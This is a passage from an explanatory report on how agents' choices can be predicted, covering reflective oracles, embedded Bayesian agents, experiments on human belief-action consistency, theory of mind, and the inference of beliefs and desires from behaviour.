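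In computer science, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers a certain type of question, even if no ordinary program could. A halting oracle, for example, answers whether a given program will ever stop. It would not help here, because it answers questions about ordinary programs, and Ann and Bob would be programs that consult an oracle. A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that consult that very oracle. Every question has the form "Does this machine return 1 with probability above *p*?", and the answers follow three rules:

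- If the probability is above *p*, the answer is yes.
- If it is below *p*, the answer is no.
- If it is exactly *p*, the answer may be random, with any odds.

The random answers prevent a paradox. A liar machine asks the oracle whether the machine will return 1 with probability above one half, and then does the opposite, returning 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. Suppose the oracle answers yes with probability *x*, so that the machine returns 1 with probability 1 − *x*. If 1 − *x* were above one half, the oracle would always have to answer yes, and the machine would never return 1. If 1 − *x* were below one half, the oracle would always have to answer no, and the machine would always return 1. Both cases are contradictions, so *x* must be 1/2. The machine then returns 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the rules allow a random answer. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that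 some oracle can satisfy the rules for all machines at once.

#### An agent that asks one question

With such an oracle, an agent can choose between two acts, which we can call 0 and 1, by asking a single question:

1. Express the agent's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Describe a comparison machine that simulates the world once with the agent doing 1 and once with the agent doing 0. If the resulting utilities are *u*₁ and *u*₀, the machine returns 1 with probability (*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1)/2.
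3. Overall, the machine returns 1 with probability above one half exactly when act 1 has the higher expected utility.
4. Ask the oracle whether that probability is above one half. Do 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no.

Suppose Ann gets 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and Bob's program shows heads with probability 0.7. Her expected payoff is 0.7 from heads and 0.3 from tails. If heads is act 1, her comparison machine returns 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.3 + 1)/2 = 0.7, so the oracle's answer is yes and she shows heads.

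Ann never runs the comparison machine. Its description includes Bob's program, which contains a question about a comparison machine whose description includes Ann's program. Despite this circularity, both players always reach a decision, because each asks only one question and acts on the answer.

If both players in matching pennies choose this way, each shows heads half the time. If Bob were more likely to show heads than tails, the oracle's answers would always lead Ann to show heads. They would then always lead Bob to show tails, which contradicts the assumption. A similar contradiction follows if Bob is more likely to show tails, and the same reasoning applies to Ann. Fallenstein and colleagues proved more generally that the probabilities with which such agents act form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle follows its rules for the agents' questions. For every Nash equilibrium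 of a game, there is also a reflective oracle that leads the agents to play it.

This is one explanation of why an indifferent player would mix in the right proportions. When Ann's options tie, the oracle's random answer determines what she does, not her beliefs or desires. The odds of that answer have to be 50/50 because any other odds would break Bob's tie and make the oracle's answers to him wrong. In the Stag Hunt, the oracle also selects the equilibrium. With one reflective oracle both players hunt stag, and with another both hunt hare, although their payoffs and programs are the same. Predicting these agents would therefore require knowing which oracle they were using.

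### A prior over every program

Fallenstein and colleagues' agents have each other's programs built into their models of the world. Wyeth and colleagues apply reflective oracles to players who do not know each other's strategies, and find a large collection of strategies that meets Kalai and Lehrer's condition. The collection contains every strategy that a program can carry out if it can toss coins and consult a single oracle that all the players share.

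1. There is a list of all such programs, so a player can give every one of them some positive prior probability, such as 1/2 to the first, 1/4 to the second and so on. Some programs get stuck and never produce an act. In those cases the oracle supplies the missing probabilities.
2. The player's forecast is a weighted average of what all the programs would do. A program with access to the oracle can calculate this average as precisely as it likes.
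3. The player can then find a best response by asking the oracle which act is worth more, as in the one-question agent. Her own strategy is therefore also a program that consults the oracle.
4. So her strategy is on the other players' lists and has a positive probability there. Every player's prior contains a grain of truth.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies, and the players' behaviour approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care very little about the future end up showing each face about half the time, though none of them sets out to randomise. Each player takes the better act, and when the two acts are equally good, the oracle's random answer determines the choice.

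Nachbar's result does not apply to the collection because the collection fails his condition on deterministic strategies. One strategy in the collection queries the oracle on day *t* about the *t*-th program on the list, then does the opposite of what that program would do. Every deterministic strategy is on the list, so for each one there is a day when this contrary strategy has no chance of matching it.

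#### The reply to Foster and Young

Wyeth and colleagues give two reasons why Foster and Young's theorem does not contradict theirs. One is that their collection is *countable*, meaning that its members can be listed, whereas Foster and Young add arbitrary real numbers to the payoffs. Programs can work only with payoffs they can compute. The computable numbers can also be listed, so a draw from a continuous range has zero probability of producing one. Foster and Young's theorem holds for almost all payoffs, and the players here have payoffs from the set it leaves out.

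The other reason is that the oracle influences the players' forecasts. Each forecast averages over all programs, including those that sometimes get stuck, and the oracle determines what probabilities to give their acts. Wyeth and colleagues argue that this is enough to make the values of heads and tails exactly equal. In Foster and Young's example, nothing could adjust Bob's forecast of 0.127 to suit his tastes.

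Neither theorem describes real players closely. A computer stores a payoff to a limited number of digits, so Foster and Young's continuous range is an idealisation. But computable payoffs alone do not produce ties. The players' forecasts must also be exactly right for each other's payoffs, which requires a shared oracle.

#### When other players' payoffs are no use

Wyeth and colleagues describe repeated games in which a player learns to predict the others without modelling their desires. She does not know their payoffs, but "that information would not be useful anyway", because she does not assume that they are playing optimally. Her prior covers goal-seeking programs, careless programs and programs that repeat a fixed pattern. Her forecasts become accurate as she learns which of these fits.

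The remark would not hold for a player who thought the others were probably rational. If she learned what Bob wanted, she could give more probability to programs that pursue it well, which would reduce her mistakes. Suppose his program is deterministic and 1,000 bits long, and she gives it a prior probability of 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰. By the doubling argument, she could give his actual next act a probability of 50% or less up to 1,000 times. If knowing his goal raised the program's prior probability to 1/1000, the limit would fall to nine. In an endless game she learns to predict him either way, but in a game of 50 rounds, knowing his goal could be decisive.

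#### Unknown games and the shared oracle

Wyeth and colleagues also consider players who don't know what game they are in, or even that other players exist. Bayesian players can get stuck here, because a player who believes that anything new would be disastrous never tries it, and so never finds out that she is wrong. To avoid this, the players use *Thompson sampling*, in which each player occasionally picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. The probability that each player's strategy is close to a best response then approaches 1 over time.

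The oracle is the biggest idealisation in these results. No program can do exactly what it does. A program can approximate some reflective oracles with a series of guesses that converge on the right values, but no one can ever be sure how close the guesses are. Wyeth and colleagues also admit that the assumption that all players use the *same* oracle is hard to justify. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. In a Stag Hunt, two players with different oracles might each confidently expect a different equilibrium, with no guarantee that either would discover its mistake.

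### Players who predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues study players who also predict their own acts. They call these players *embedded* Bayesian agents, because each treats herself as part of the world she is predicting. She has beliefs about whole *universes*, each of which specifies how everyone behaves, including her. After every round she updates on both what she did and what she saw, because her own acts are evidence about which universe she is in.

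Their leading example is the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an AI agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself and has conclusive proof of this. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0, so defecting dominates cooperating. But an agent that treats its own choice as evidence of its copy's choice expects them to match. It therefore compares the 2 from mutual cooperation with the 1 from mutual defection, and cooperates.

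The same calculation works for players who are only similar. Suppose an agent gives these probabilities to four universes:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Agent defects** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the agent cooperates, only the top row remains possible, and the other player is now 80% likely to cooperate, so cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If the agent defects, the other is 80% likely to defect, so defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The agent should therefore cooperate. More generally, if *s* is the probability that the other player does the same as the agent, cooperating is worth 2*s* and defecting is worth 3 − 2*s*, so cooperating is better when *s* is above three quarters.

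An agent that ignored the evidence from its own act would use the other player's 50% chance of cooperating before either acts, which makes cooperating worth 1 and defecting worth 2. Philosophers call this approach *causal decision theory*, because it evaluates an act only by what the act brings about. *Evidential decision theory* instead recommends the act that would be the best news. The agents described by Fallenstein and colleagues follow causal decision theory, and those of Meulemans and colleagues follow evidential decision theory. The two calculations above use the same payoffs and the same probabilities for the four universes, so a predictor who knew these but not the agent's decision theory could not tell whether it would cooperate.

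The embedded agent's beliefs are action-dependent, like those of Larrouy and Lecouteux's simulating players, so Binmore's point that neither player can make the other cooperate applies here too. Meulemans and colleagues accept this. In each of their universes the players act independently, and the link between their acts exists only in the agent's uncertainty about which universe is real. They think the link is reasonable because agents often resemble each other for a reason, such as sharing genes, being instances of the same AI model, or having found the same solution to a similar problem. The two decision theories still disagree about whether an act's being good news is a reason to do it, and someone can accept all of the above and deny that it is.

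#### Why similarity gets a head start

Meulemans and colleagues also argue that an agent with a good prior will expect some similarity between agents. They use a *Solomonoff prior*, which gives more probability to universes that a shorter program can describe. A universe with two copies of one agent needs only one description of that agent, plus an instruction to use it twice. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents of the same complexity might take about 2,000. They prove that under such a prior an agent's own strategy always carries some information about the rest of the world.

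As in simulation theory, the agent uses itself as a model of others, even in situations where it has never observed them. This helps only if the others really are similar to it. Meulemans and colleagues point out that expecting similarity can make an agent slower to learn about others who are unlike it.

#### Problems with predicting oneself

An agent that predicts its own actions faces difficulties that other players don't. If it were certain that it would cooperate, it could not work out what the other player would do if it defected, because its beliefs would include no universe in which it defected. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a *grain of uncertainty*: the agent must give every possible history and act a positive probability. This makes the calculation possible, but not necessarily accurate. After a thousand rounds of mutual cooperation, the agent's prediction of what would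 follow a defection still depends largely on its prior.

What the agent is trying to predict also depends on its own beliefs. Changing its prior may change what it does, and so change which universe is the real one. A grain of truth is therefore at least as hard to secure here as it was for Kalai and Lehrer's players. Meulemans and colleagues secure it in two ways. They extend the reflective oracle to universes that include the agent itself, and they introduce the *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor whose hypotheses can include universes containing agents that use the same predictor.

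If the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, they learn to predict themselves and each other. In repeated games they approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs fit everything that happens. An agent's beliefs about what would have happened had it acted differently may still be wrong, and agents may disagree about this. They reach an equilibrium based on how similar they really are only under further conditions.

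These agents are as idealised as those of Wyeth and colleagues. The ideal versions consider every computable universe, and the best-responding ones plan over an infinite future, which no physical machine could do. The twin also has conclusive proof that its opponent is a copy, whereas a real agent would have to estimate the similarity. With the payoffs above, an agent that is 80% sure the other player will do as it does should cooperate. But if the other player will defect regardless, the agent gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have got by defecting.

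## What experiments with people show

The players in these theorems always choose a best response to their beliefs. To find out whether people do the same, experimenters ask them how likely an opponent is to choose each act. They then check whether the act each person chose was a best response to those probabilities.

### Stated beliefs and choices

In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had people play 14 different two-player games once each, with three actions available to each player. On average, people failed to best respond to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. Someone choosing at random would fail in about two thirds of them, so the beliefs were only loosely related to the choices.

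The stated beliefs also showed deeper strategic thinking than the choices did. Theorists often describe depth of thinking in levels. A *level-1* player assumes that the other player is equally likely to choose any act, and best responds to that. A *level-2* player assumes that she is facing a level-1 player. Take this game, with payoffs in points:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 20, 20 | 30, 10 |
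| **Bottom** | 30, 10 | 10, 5 |

A level-1 row player chooses Top, which earns 25 points on average, compared with 20 for Bottom. A level-1 column player chooses Left, which earns 15 on average, compared with 7.5 for Right. A level-2 row player expects the column player to choose Left, and so chooses Bottom, which then earns 30 points instead of 20. So a row player who says that Left is very likely and then chooses Top has the beliefs of a level-2 player but acts like a level-1 player.

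Later experiments mostly found closer agreement. In *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* (Rey-Biel, 2009), people played ten games with three actions each, and 67% of their choices were best responses to their stated beliefs. *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024) lists results from seven studies, ranging from 52% in Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's study to 89% in a game with only two actions.

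Part of that spread comes from the number of acts, because a player choosing at random will best respond 50% of the time with two acts and 33% with three. If a player best responds a fraction *s* of the time and otherwise picks at random among *n* acts, her measured rate will be *s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*. Rey-Biel's 67% and the 75% that Nyarko and Schotter found in 2002 with two acts both correspond to an *s* of about one half. For Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker *s* is only 0.28, and for the 89% study it is 0.78. The studies therefore do differ, but the raw percentages measure those differences poorly.

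People may form beliefs about an opponent only when an experimenter asks for them, which could explain the failures. If so, beliefs that people state after choosing may have had nothing to do with the choice. Some of Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's players stated their beliefs first, and their rate was higher, but still only 59%. Stating beliefs first also made little difference to which acts people chose, though *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games* (Alempaki, Colman and colleagues, 2021) cites other studies in which it did affect choices, depending on the game.

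### Wanting something other than money

All these rates rest on the assumption that players want as much money as possible for themselves. If a player also cares what the other person gets, her choice may be a best response given her beliefs and real desires, but the experimenter will still count it as a mistake.

Alempaki and colleagues tried to measure the desires as well. A hundred students at the University of Nottingham played eight games with three acts each, for prizes of up to £10. Before choosing in each game, students ranked all the possible pairs of payoffs to themselves and the other player from best to worst. They then estimated how many of the ten people in the other role would choose each act. Both answers stayed on the screen while they chose. Any one of the three tasks could determine their pay, so they had a reason to take each seriously.

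| | Best responses, judged by own money | Best responses, judged by own ranking |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 students | 54% | 57% |
| 55 whose rankings showed no clear concern about inequality | 55% | 55% |
| 44 whose rankings showed a dislike of inequality | 54% | 61% |

The rankings improved the predictions only for students who cared about something besides their own money, which suggests that the rankings measured a real desire. But the improvement was small. A regression in the working-paper version by Alempaki and colleagues helps to explain why. On average, a £1 gap between the two players' earnings lowered an outcome in the rankings about as much as a 16p cut in the student's own earnings.

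Suppose a student with that average attitude is sure which act the other player will choose, and can get either £6 for each of them or £7 for herself and nothing for him. If she cared only about money, she would take the £7. Her dislike of inequality reduces its value to her to about £7 − 0.16 × £7 = £5.88, so she should choose £6 each. If the selfish option paid £8, it would be worth about £6.72 to her, and she should take it. Adding this social preference changes the prediction only when the money amounts are close.

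Modelling risk aversion by replacing each payoff with its square root left the overall rate at 54%. However, students tended to avoid an act that could lead to the lowest payoff in the game, even when that act was the best one given their beliefs. They may have disliked the worst outcome in a way that the square root doesn't capture. Or they may have followed a rule such as maximin, in which case a more accurate list of their desires would not have predicted their choices. The results are consistent with both explanations.

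The rankings also recorded only the order of the outcomes, so Alempaki and colleagues had to treat the step from first to second place as equal to the step from eighth to ninth when they calculated best responses. Some of the remaining "mistakes" may be best responses given how strongly the players preferred some outcomes to others, which nobody measured.

Still, unmeasured desires or lack of thought probably do not explain everything. Another 94 students played the same games without ranking anything or stating any beliefs, and their choices did not differ significantly from those of the first group. Students were also less likely to choose a worse act when they stood to lose more by it, as one would expect if their choices contained some random error.

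### Beliefs that don't stay still

Wolff and Folli suspected that the randomness was in the beliefs. Someone betting on a football match might think her team has a 60% chance of winning, then lower the figure to 33% on the way home when she remembers that its best scorer is injured. Her belief has changed even though she has learned nothing new. In their model, a person has a range of possible beliefs and draws one each time she needs it.

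Suppose a player chooses one of two boxes and wins a prize if her opponent picks the other one. Each time she judges the chance that he will pick the left box, she draws a number between 30% and 90%, with all values equally likely. The average is 60%, so she ought to pick the right box. But a third of the range is below 50%, so she will pick the left box a third of the time. She draws again when the experimenter asks for her belief, so the chance that her stated belief and her choice agree is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, or 56%. The experimenter would conclude that she ignores her beliefs almost half the time, although each choice was a best response to what she believed at that moment.

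In the main experiment, 55 people in Konstanz made 24 choices among four labelled boxes. They won €7 if they avoided the box that a randomly selected person had chosen in an experiment about a year earlier. This design removes most doubts about what participants wanted. There are only two outcomes, so risk aversion makes no difference, and a choice cannot affect the earlier player's earnings. Anyone who wants the €7 should pick the box she thinks the other person was least likely to have chosen. People did so about 68% of the time, which by the formula above gives an *s* of 0.57.

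Before choosing, people saw anywhere from none to all 360 of the earlier players' choices. Wolff and Folli expected people with more information to act more consistently, but found no such effect. They developed the sampling model afterwards to explain this. Information that agrees with a person's first guess narrows her range of beliefs, but information that contradicts it can widen the range, and in this experiment the two effects cancelled out.

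The researchers built the model after seeing the data, so the follow-up experiments are better evidence. In one, people stated their beliefs, waited seven seconds without receiving new information, and stated them again. They often gave different answers, and the model predicted when they would. A third experiment also linked uncertain beliefs to inconsistent choices. If this is right, a predictor who asks Ann for her belief in the morning may get an honest answer that differs from the belief she acts on in the afternoon.

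### How people interpret each other

The experiments described so far use beliefs to predict choices. People often have to reason in the opposite direction, inferring what someone believes and wants from what she does. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) studied this in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, using short animations of a hungry student on a university campus.

Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) visit a campus that has only two parking spots for them. In one animation, a student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck. He walks past it and round a building until he can see the other spot, where the Lebanese truck is parked. Then he goes back to the Korean truck. Most viewers conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had hoped to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although it never appears.

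Baker and colleagues explain such judgements with a model of choice that is used to infer the student's beliefs and desires from his path. In this model, the student usually does what has the highest expected utility, with a little utility subtracted for each step. The model calculates how likely each of many combinations of beliefs and desires would be to produce the path he took, then updates the probability of each combination by Bayes' rule.

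Beliefs and desires have to be inferred together because what can be learned about one from the student's path depends on the other. Suppose Korean food is worth 40 to him and each step he walks subtracts 1. He is standing at the Korean truck, and the hidden spot is ten steps away. If he values Mexican food at *m* and gives probability *p* to the Mexican truck being there, going to look is worth *p*(*m* − 10) + (1 − *p*)(40 − 20). This is more than 40 if *p*(*m* − 30) > 20, so he should go if *p* is above 29% when *m* = 100, but only if *p* is above 67% when *m* = 60. His walk could therefore mean that he loves Mexican food and thinks the truck might be there, or that he mildly prefers Mexican food and is fairly confident the truck is there.

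In the 2011 experiment, 16 people rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the hidden spot. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) reported a fuller analysis, again with 16 people, in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. The table shows the correlation between each model's ratings and people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

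| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **2011, 54 scenarios** | | |
| Full model | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Student never updates his beliefs | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| **2017, 73 scenarios** | | |
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement cues only, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 |

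Leaving out false beliefs made the model worse at matching people's judgements about both desires and beliefs. This is good evidence that people use each to work out the other. But the last row shows results for a simple formula based on which way the student moved, with ten weights fitted to people's answers. It matched their judgements about beliefs as well as the full model did, though it did much worse on desires.

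The formula based on movement cues did worse in the 2017 paper's second experiment. Viewers knew which food the student preferred and had to work out from his path where three hidden food carts were. The formula's answers correlated with theirs at 0.61, against 0.91 for the full model. The model that included the student's beliefs fitted best even though the viewers weren't asked about those beliefs.

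None of the alternatives kept the student's beliefs and removed only his desires, so these experiments don't test whether people could manage with beliefs alone. The participants were also explaining a path they had seen, not predicting a choice in a game. The results also don't distinguish simulation theory from theory-theory, the question behind Stuchlý and colleagues' experiment on attitudes to risk, because a viewer could reach the same ratings by applying a theory of choice or by imagining what would make her walk round the building herself.

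### Predictions learned from data

A predictor might do better by ignoring theories and learning from many human choices. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected 93,460 choices in 2,416 two-player games, where each player had two possible actions. A computer generated the games at random, with payoffs from 1 to 50 points. Each participant played 20 games, each against a new opponent, without learning the results, so the data show how people play a game the first time they see it.

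Zhu and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict what share of people would choose each row. Its input was the game's eight payoffs, with no information about beliefs, best responses or equilibrium. They compared other models with the network using a measure called *completeness*. A model scores 0% if it predicts no better than guessing and 100% if it predicts as well as the network.

Nash equilibrium scored 22%. A model from behavioural game theory scored 82% by assuming that people are level-1 players who dislike risk and choose with some noise. In this model, the probability of choosing Top over Bottom is

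*P*(Top) = 1 / (1 + exp(−η[EU(Top) − EU(Bottom)])),

where η measures how strongly the player responds to a difference in expected utility. In the example at the start of this section, a level-1 row player thinks Top is worth 5 points more than Bottom. If we ignore risk aversion, she chooses it 73% of the time when η is 0.2 and 56% of the time when η is 0.05. A level-2 player with η = 0.2 who thinks her opponent is equally noisy expects Left with a probability of 82%, and so chooses Bottom 71% of the time.

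The usual models give η the same value in every game. Zhu and colleagues closed most of the remaining gap by letting it vary. They kept the equations but used a neural network to set two values of η for each payoff matrix, the player's own and the one she attributes to her opponent. This raised completeness to 96% with everybody at level 2, and to 97% when the mixture of levels could vary too. Variation in people's own η mattered more than variation in the η they attributed to others, so games seem to differ mainly in how hard it is to act well on a belief.

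Zhu and colleagues interpret a low η as a sign that a game is difficult. They built an index of difficulty from features of the payoffs, such as how many steps of reasoning lead to the equilibrium, and tested it on 500 new games with about 1,000 new people. In games rated harder on the index, people took longer to choose and were less sure they had chosen well, though both correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24).

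The index also includes how unequal the payoffs are. The equations count only the player's own points, so if some people care about fairness, their choices in unequal games will look like noise, and the network can lower η to fit those choices. Being torn between fairness and profit could also make people slow and unsure. Some of the improvement from 82% to 96% may therefore come from desires that the model leaves out, rather than from difficulty.

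The original network forecasts behaviour, but unlike a count of Bob's past mornings, it works in games that none of its subjects have played. It can do this only because its input includes the payoffs. These show what is at stake for each player in a new game, and the network has learned from thousands of other games how people respond to such stakes. It would probably fail if the players didn't want points, for example if they were trying to lose.

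The network also predicts what share of a population will choose an act, not what any particular person will do. Even if it correctly predicts that 70% of people will choose Top, we can't tell from this whether Ann will. Zhu and colleagues excluded games in which every equilibrium requires mixing, such as Goeree and Holt's matching pennies, so their results don't show how well a network would predict choices in those games.

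### Playing an unfamiliar board game

In a game with two acts, a player can compare every outcome. A board game has too many possible outcomes for that, and a beginner has no experience to draw on. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast, flat goal-directed simulation to reason about novel problems*, studied what beginners do in 121 games related to noughts and crosses. The games varied in board size, the number of pieces a player could place in a turn and the rules for winning, and almost all were new to the participants. More than 1,000 people took part across several experiments.

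Their model, the "Intuitive Gamer", looks only one move ahead. It gives each legal move a score with three parts:

- how much the move helps to complete the player's own line
- how much it blocks the opponent's line
- how close it is to the centre of the board

It then chooses a move at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely. To judge whether a game is fair before playing it, the model simulates a handful of complete games in which both sides play this way and checks which side tends to win.

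Collins and colleagues compared the Intuitive Gamer with an "Expert Gamer" that looks about five moves ahead, an even more powerful AI search method, and a player who moves at random. The Intuitive Gamer matched people significantly better than the expert-level models did. It fitted their judgements about games they had only read about, the moves they made in their first game, and the moves they expected other beginners to make. It is also about 700 times faster than the Expert Gamer.

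The Intuitive Gamer chooses its moves without any conjecture about what its opponent will do. If the opponent has three pieces in a row and needs four, it blocks the line because the line would help the opponent win, without estimating how likely the opponent is to complete it. It uses both players' goals and almost nothing about their beliefs. A model with goals and hardly any beliefs can therefore predict beginners well, at least in games where both players can see the whole board and the rules state the goal.

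The same model fits both people's own moves and their predictions of other people's moves, as one would expect from simulation theory. But someone who had learned the general rule that players extend their own lines and block their opponents' would make the same predictions. The Expert Gamer model both looks further ahead and scores positions differently, so the comparison with it cannot by itself show which difference makes the expert less like a beginner.

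In some of the 121 games, the player who completes a line loses. Past acts are a poor guide to play in these games, as in Qi and Vul's tournaments. Someone relying on them would expect people to build lines here too, but players who have read the rules and want to win should avoid doing so.

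## Inferring beliefs and desires from behaviour

Someone predicting a beginner's move in a board game can learn the beginner's goal from the rules. More often, a predictor sees only what a person does and must infer both the person's beliefs and desires from that.

Suppose Ann watches Bob play a coin game against Carol, and he shows heads. He may want the faces to match or to differ, and he may think Carol is 70% or 30% likely to show heads. If the result he wants is worth 1 to him and the other result −1, his better act is worth 0.4 in every case:

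| | Thinks heads is 70% likely | Thinks heads is 30% likely |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants a match** | Shows heads | Shows tails |
| **Wants a mismatch** | Shows tails | Shows heads |

Ann can rule out two of the four cells. The remaining two differ in both what Bob wants and what he believes. Watching him show heads another hundred times won't help her as long as his belief stays the same. But suppose a reliable friend tells Bob that Carol is 90% likely to show heads. Bob will then show heads if he wants a match and tails if he wants a mismatch, so Ann can tell which he wants, provided she knows what the friend told him and that he believed it.

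If any belief can lead to any act, given a suitable desire, then an observer can't infer an agent's beliefs from its acts alone.

### Choices between bets

Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Leonard Savage in 1954 showed how to separate an agent's beliefs from its desires by offering it bets. The basic idea is to keep the prize the same and change the event that wins it. If Bob would rather have $10 if Carol shows heads than $10 if she shows tails, he thinks heads is more likely. It doesn't matter how much he wants $10, as long as he wants it at all.

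Ramsey's method also gives exact numbers. The holiday example near the start of this report measured utility with a lottery whose chances everybody knew. Ramsey did without known chances:

1. Find an event that Bob doesn't care about in itself, and for which he is indifferent between "Cardiff if it happens, Amsterdam if it doesn't" and the same bet with the cities swapped. Since he prefers Cardiff, he must think the event is 50% likely.
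2. Use that event to build a scale. With Cardiff at 1 and Amsterdam at 0, a holiday that he finds exactly as good as the bet has a utility of 0.5. One that he finds as good as an even bet between that holiday and Cardiff has a utility of 0.75.
3. Use the scale to measure his other beliefs. Say Bangkok comes out at 0.75, and Bob is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a bet that sends him to Cardiff if Carol shows heads and to Amsterdam if she doesn't. His probability for heads is then 0.75.

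Savage worked from an agent's preferences among acts in general. As Larrouy and Lecouteux explain, he proved that if those preferences are consistent in certain ways, we can find a utility function and a set of probabilities such that the agent always chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

Both methods work only if a prize is worth the same whichever event wins it. Suppose a farmer is indifferent between winning £100 if there is a drought and £200 if there isn't. If a pound is always worth the same to him, he must think a drought is 2/3 likely, since 2/3 × 100 = 1/3 × 200. But a farmer with a failed crop needs money badly. If a pound is worth twice as much to him in a drought, the same indifference means he thinks a drought is 1/2 likely. His bets reveal only the probability he gives to a drought multiplied by the value of a pound to him if one comes.

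More bets of this kind won't separate the two numbers. The farmer prefers more money to less in either kind of weather, so his choices can meet all of Savage's conditions. Economists who calculate his probabilities have to assume that his utility does not depend on the state of the world, and they can't test that assumption from his choices.

Siniscalchi (2021) describes the same technique for games in which players move simultaneously. The experimenter offers each player side bets on what the others will do, and the winnings count towards the player's total payoff. This can cause a further difficulty, because a player may use a bet as insurance. Suppose Bob is committed to hunting stag, which earns him 3 dollars if Ann joins him and nothing if she hunts hare. He thinks she is 60% likely to join him, and his utility is the square root of his dollars. He can bet on stag or hare, and wins an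 extra dollar if he is right. Betting on stag is worth 0.6 × √4 = 1.2 to him, and betting on hare is worth 0.6 × √3 + 0.4 × √1, or about 1.44. He therefore bets on hare, although he thinks stag is more likely. Experimenters can avoid this by choosing at random whether to pay for the game or the bet.

### Reading payoffs off choices in a game

Economists who read payoffs as revealed preference would rather not attribute desires to players. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argues that revealed preference is an unclear notion that economists should abandon. He accepts that they have good reason to want testable theories, but does not accept that they must therefore avoid mentioning mental states. He writes that "there would be nothing left for game theory to do" if the payoffs already recorded which strategy each player chose (quoted in Larrouy and Lecouteux).

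In a Stag Hunt, Bob hunts stag on Monday because he thinks Ann is 60% likely to do the same. On Tuesday he hears that she has lost her nerve, so he hunts hare. An economist who gave stag the higher payoff on Monday because Bob chose it would have to give hare the higher payoff on Tuesday, and would mistake a change in his expectations for a change in his tastes.

Ken Binmore, who defends revealed preference, proposes a more careful procedure. He would ask what each player would do if that player knew the other's choice in advance, and fill in the payoff matrix from the answers. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, replies that a player who knows this is no longer facing the same game. Choices made in the game itself cannot define its payoffs, because an observer who relies on the theory sees only what players do in equilibrium, and because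 the players never get to choose among all the outcomes. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, neither player can choose mutual cooperation over mutual defection, although both would. Lehtinen agrees with Binmore that a rational player defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, but thinks this follows from the player's preferences and rationality and is not true by definition.

Even by asking Binmore's questions, a predictor couldn't find Bob's threshold for hunting stag. Bob would hunt stag if told that Ann will hunt stag, and hare if told that she will hunt hare. Those answers fit both the first Stag Hunt matrix in this report, where his threshold is 50%, and Skyrms's payoffs, where it is 75%. To find the threshold, the predictor needs to know how strong Bob's preferences are, so she has to offer him gambles or already know what he believes.

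### A clever hunter or a kind one

In the Stag Hunt, a hunter may pass up a rabbit because he has worked out that his partner is going for the stag, or because he wants his partner to do well. *Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) presents a model of the game in which this belief and this desire can produce identical behaviour.

Players in the model move around a maze and differ in how deeply they reason about each other. A first-order player ignores his partner's goals and assumes the partner moves at random. A second-order player assumes his partner is a first-order player, and so on. Anyone can catch a rabbit alone, so low-order players chase rabbits, while high-order players tend to cooperate to hunt the stag.

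Yoshida and colleagues then replaced the player's sophisticated reasoning with a different utility function. They calculated the payoffs that would lead a first-order player to value every position in the maze as a high-order player does. Under these new payoffs, positions that are good for the partner become attractive in themselves. The resulting altruist never thinks about his partner's plans, but at equilibrium he behaves exactly like a selfish high-order player.

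Before the players reach equilibrium, however, a selfish player will change his strategy as he learns his partner's, while the altruist will not. In the experiment, six people each played 40 rounds of a stag hunt with two computer partners, switching partners every ten rounds. A rabbit was worth 10 points to whoever caught it, and a stag 20 to each hunter. One partner usually went for a rabbit, and the other chased the stag even when a rabbit was close by. A model in which people kept estimating their partner's level of strategic reasoning and played one level above it explained their moves much better than any model with a fixed level.

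This is good evidence against fixed altruism, at least in six people, but it doesn't show that they were selfish. Someone who likes to help helpful partners would also have to work out which kind of partner he had, and would change his play too. An experimenter could separate these explanations by keeping the partner's behaviour the same but no longer giving the partner points for the stag. A selfish player would play as before, while someone who wanted his partner to do well would have less reason to help.

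### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Computer scientists call inferring an agent's desires from its behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a *reward function*, which gives a number to each act in each situation, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and tries to find a reward function that would explain it. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the field with a branch of economics that developed much the same mathematics separately.

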